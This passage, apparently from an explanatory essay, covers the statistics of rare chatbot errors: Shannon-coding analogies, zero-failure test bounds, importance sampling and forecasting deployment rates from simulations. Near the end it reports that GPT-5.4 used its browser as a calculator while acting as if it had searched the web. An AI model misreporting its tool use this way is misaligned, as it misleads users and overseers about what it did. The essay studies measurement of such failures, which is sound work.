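Their example is Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, which concerns how far we can compress random data with little risk of losing any of it.

Suppose each of the bakery's customers buys either a white loaf or a rye loaf. Each has a one in ten chance of buying rye, independently of the others, and the bakery wants to store the choices of 1,000 customers in order. Writing 0 for white and 1 for rye takes 1,000 bits. But most records contain roughly 100 rye loaves, so the bakery can assign a number to each possible record with at most 130 rye loaves and store that number instead. There are just under 2^553 of these records, so 553 bits are enough. The code fails if more than 130 customers buy rye, which happens in about one record in 1,000.

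This code works 99.9 percent of the time, even though it fails on all but about one in 2^447 of the 2^1000 possible records.

Shannon's theorem generalizes the example. The entropy H measures in bits how unpredictable a single choice is, and here it is

H = −0.1 · log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469.

For any tolerances ε and δ and any large enough number of customers m, some set of records has a total probability above 1 − δ, and each record in it can be encoded in at most about m(H + ε) bits. With enough customers, the bakery can therefore make failures as rare as it likes while using barely more than 0.469 bits per customer. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that hallucinations can be negligible in the same sense, wherever information theory works without practical problems.

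The comparison supports their main point, that the number of failing inputs is the wrong measure. It is less convincing as a reason to tolerate a chatbot's errors, because the bakery knows much more about its code than about its chatbot.

Anyone who knows what share of customers buy rye can calculate the code's failure probability in advance. If that share rises from 10 to 13 percent, the code fails nearly half the time. For a language model, nobody knows the query distribution exactly, and even a complete list of queries wouldn't show which answers are wrong. Developers therefore have to estimate the error rate from a sample, using a judge that also makes mistakes.

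The bakery also knows when the code fails, because it has counted more than 130 rye loaves. It can store those records in full and add one bit to every record to mark which method it used. The average length of a stored record then rises from 553 bits to about 554.4, and the code never fails. Shannon's theorem therefore doesn't require engineers to lose any data.

The same remedy works for Suzuki and colleagues' memorizer, because the bakery can check whether a question is in the table and pass it to its staff if it isn't. A neural network gives no such signal, since a wrong price looks just like a right one. Its confidence can help, but in Guo and Li's theorem the optimal model gives some invalid card numbers the same score as valid ones. So the comparison with Shannon's code fits the lookup table in the proof better than the chatbots people use.

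Xu and colleagues draw the stricter conclusion that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside help, such as human control, a knowledge base or "fences" (a list of critical tasks that nobody should fully automate with these models). They call this a direct corollary of their theorem, but the theorem doesn't rule out a program that always runs a set of traffic lights safely or a chatbot that never misquotes the bakery's prices.

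Their advice may still be right for a different reason. They think errors in decisions about human life are very likely to be unacceptable, and if so, even a low error rate may be too high. This fits Suzuki and colleagues' view that whether an error rate is low enough depends on the domain.

### Totals, long answers and costs

Suppose 1.2 billion people each ask a chatbot one question a week, and one answer in 10,000 is wrong. The average number of wrong answers per week is

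1.2 billion × 1/10,000 = 120,000.

An individual user, though, can expect one wrong answer in 10,000 weeks, or about 190 years. A rate that is excellent for a user with a casual question can still worry a regulator, who has to consider all users together. Even at one error in a million, 1,200 people a week get a wrong answer.

Whether the errors are independent doesn't change the average total, but it does change how they are spread among users. Independent errors affect users at random, but if the chatbot always gets a certain question wrong, it misleads everyone who asks that question. One such question, asked by 120,000 people, could account for the whole week's total.

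Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found clusters of this kind in school maths problems. They varied the names and numbers in each problem and recorded which versions the models got wrong. In a problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred when one fraction was 2/7. Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer removed random errors but not systematic ones.

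Dependence also matters within a single answer. If an answer makes 20 claims, each with a 1 percent chance of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

Suppose the chatbot occasionally confuses two people with the same name and gets all 20 claims wrong, but makes no other errors. Then only 1 percent of answers contain an error. At the other extreme, if no answer contains more than one false claim, 20 percent of answers contain an error. The average is 0.2 false claims per answer in every case. If we know only that 1 percent of claims are false, the share of 20-claim answers containing an error could be anywhere from 1 to 20 percent.

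Nor do all errors cost the same. If c(s) is the cost of a wrong answer to question s, and E is again the set of questions the chatbot gets wrong, the expected harm per question is

Σ μ(s) · c(s), where the sum is over s in E.

Suppose two chatbots each answer one question in 1,000 wrongly. The first makes only £1 errors in prices, while the second tells customers that the rye bread contains no nuts when it does. If one in 100 of these misinformed customers has an allergic reaction that costs £50,000, each of the second chatbot's errors costs £500 on average. Over a million questions, the first chatbot does £1,000 of harm and the second does £500,000. To do as little harm as the first, the second could make only one error in 500,000 questions.

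The positive theorem extends to harm if no error can do more than some fixed amount of harm C. Expected harm is then at most C · HP, so enough correct data can make it as small as we like. Without such a limit, this can fail. If the chatbot that is right for orders of up to m loaves serves the bakery's original customers, and a wrong quote costs £1 per loaf ordered, the expected cost per customer is (m + 2)/2^m pounds. This is 1.2 pence for m = 10 and approaches zero as m grows. But if a wrong quote cost £2 for one loaf and the cost doubled with every additional loaf, each order size the chatbot gets wrong would add exactly £1 to the expected cost. Because there are infinitely many such sizes, the expected cost would be infinite for every m, even though the hallucination probability approaches zero as m grows.

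No bakery faces costs like these, so the example matters only for uses where the rarest errors might also be by far the most expensive.

### What a test without errors proves

Suppose the bakery draws n questions independently from μ and the chatbot answers all of them correctly. A chatbot with hallucination probability p passes this test with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−np). This probability falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. The bakery can therefore be 95 percent confident that the hallucination probability is at most 3/n.

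| Questions answered without an error | 95% upper bound | Wrong answers per week at the bound, with 1.2 billion questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 36 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.6 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,200 |

To pass reliably, a chatbot needs a true error rate much lower than the bound. At a rate of one in 30,000, it has only a 37 percent chance of answering 30,000 questions without an error. For a 90 percent chance, it needs a rate of about one in 285,000. A single error in the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

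Answering n test questions without an error is also weak evidence that a model will answer the next n without one. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without a failure, given a stated distribution of tasks. If the failure rate equals the upper bound of 3/n, that probability is only about 5 percent. The bound is pessimistic, but if all failure rates are considered equally likely before the test, Bayes' rule still gives a probability of only (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half.

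All these figures apply only to the distribution of questions that the bakery sampled, so they no longer hold when customers start asking about other things. They also assume a perfect judge. If the judge misses half the errors, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the bakery corrects the errors it finds, it needs fresh questions for the next test, because it has already fixed the chatbot's answers to the old ones.

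### Estimating failures too rare for an ordinary test

Random testing requires many trials when failures are rare. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error of one in a million, takes about 10 million trials. Several groups looked for more efficient methods in 2025 and 2026, though most studied harmful or wasteful behaviour rather than factual errors.

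One solution is to test more of the questions that a model is likely to get wrong and correct for this afterwards, which statisticians call importance sampling. If a type of question makes up 1 percent of traffic but half of the test, each failure on it counts as one fiftieth of a failure. Kim and colleagues' program learns from early failures which versions of a problem to test more often. Random testing needed up to 156 times as many model runs to reach the same precision. On one problem, the program could distinguish gpt-oss-20b's error rate of 0.025 percent from the 0.061 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics. But the researchers could generate the problems from templates and check the answers automatically, and they left out models and problems for which they observed too few failures.

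In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to a model's random answers to a fixed question. They alter the model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, sample answers from the altered version, and weight each answer by how much more or less probable it is in the original. If the altered version makes an error 1,000 times as likely, each such error counts as one thousandth of an error.

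One method could estimate the probability of replies as rare as around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and it matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Most of the tests were on harmful replies. In a small test on hallucination, with 20 leading questions and two small models, the method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. It requires access to the model's weights, and an estimate for one question may not hold for a paraphrase. Rewording a harmful request without changing its meaning sometimes changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

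In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original, unaltered model. They devote more of the samples to unfinished answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event.

Another approach estimates the chance of a rare event by multiplying the probabilities of more common steps leading to it. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, one in ten of those produces a very long reply, and one in ten of those an extremely long one, the chance of an extremely long reply is one in 1,000. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of each step separately, with as few as 200 evaluations in total and without access to the model's weights. They studied excessively long and repetitive replies, using artificial prompts, and warn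 that their results don't estimate how often these replies occur in deployment. Applying the method to factual errors would be harder, because a wrong birthday has no obvious intermediate steps.

Fewer samples can also produce misleading estimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that existing methods can be biased or return zero for the rarest events.

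### Forecasting from small tests to large deployments

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to a larger deployment. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that it triggers an unwanted behaviour. They take the ten queries with the highest p and fit a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the share of queries with a p at least that high.

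Suppose p is 10^(−6) for the worst query in 100 and 10^(−4) for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and a straight line means it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is then 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2 percent, for the worst query in 10,000 and 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7 percent, for the worst in 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and 34 percent were too low. Unlike the 3/n bound, an extrapolation has no guarantee, because the line may bend beyond the tested range. It also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

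The worst query isn't the only danger. If n queries trigger the behaviour independently with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that it occurs at least once is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

With 100,000 queries that each have a probability of one in 100,000, this is 63 percent, although no single query looks dangerous.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts with what happened after release. To simulate deployment, they had a new model rewrite the last reply in real conversations, a method OpenAI also used for GPT-5.5. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. Their 20 categories cover disallowed content and misbehaviour such as deceiving users about tool use, but not factual errors in general.

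Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was in how often the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, which engineers may be able to fix.

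Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. But it was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

Outsiders can also use the method, but less accurately. When Williams and colleagues replaced the private conversations with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

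Even a faithful simulation can miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. The chance of seeing it there is about 10 percent, yet with 1.2 billion conversations a week, it would happen about 120 times weekly. They suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. This can't reveal failures that arise only when a new model can do things that users of the old one never asked for.
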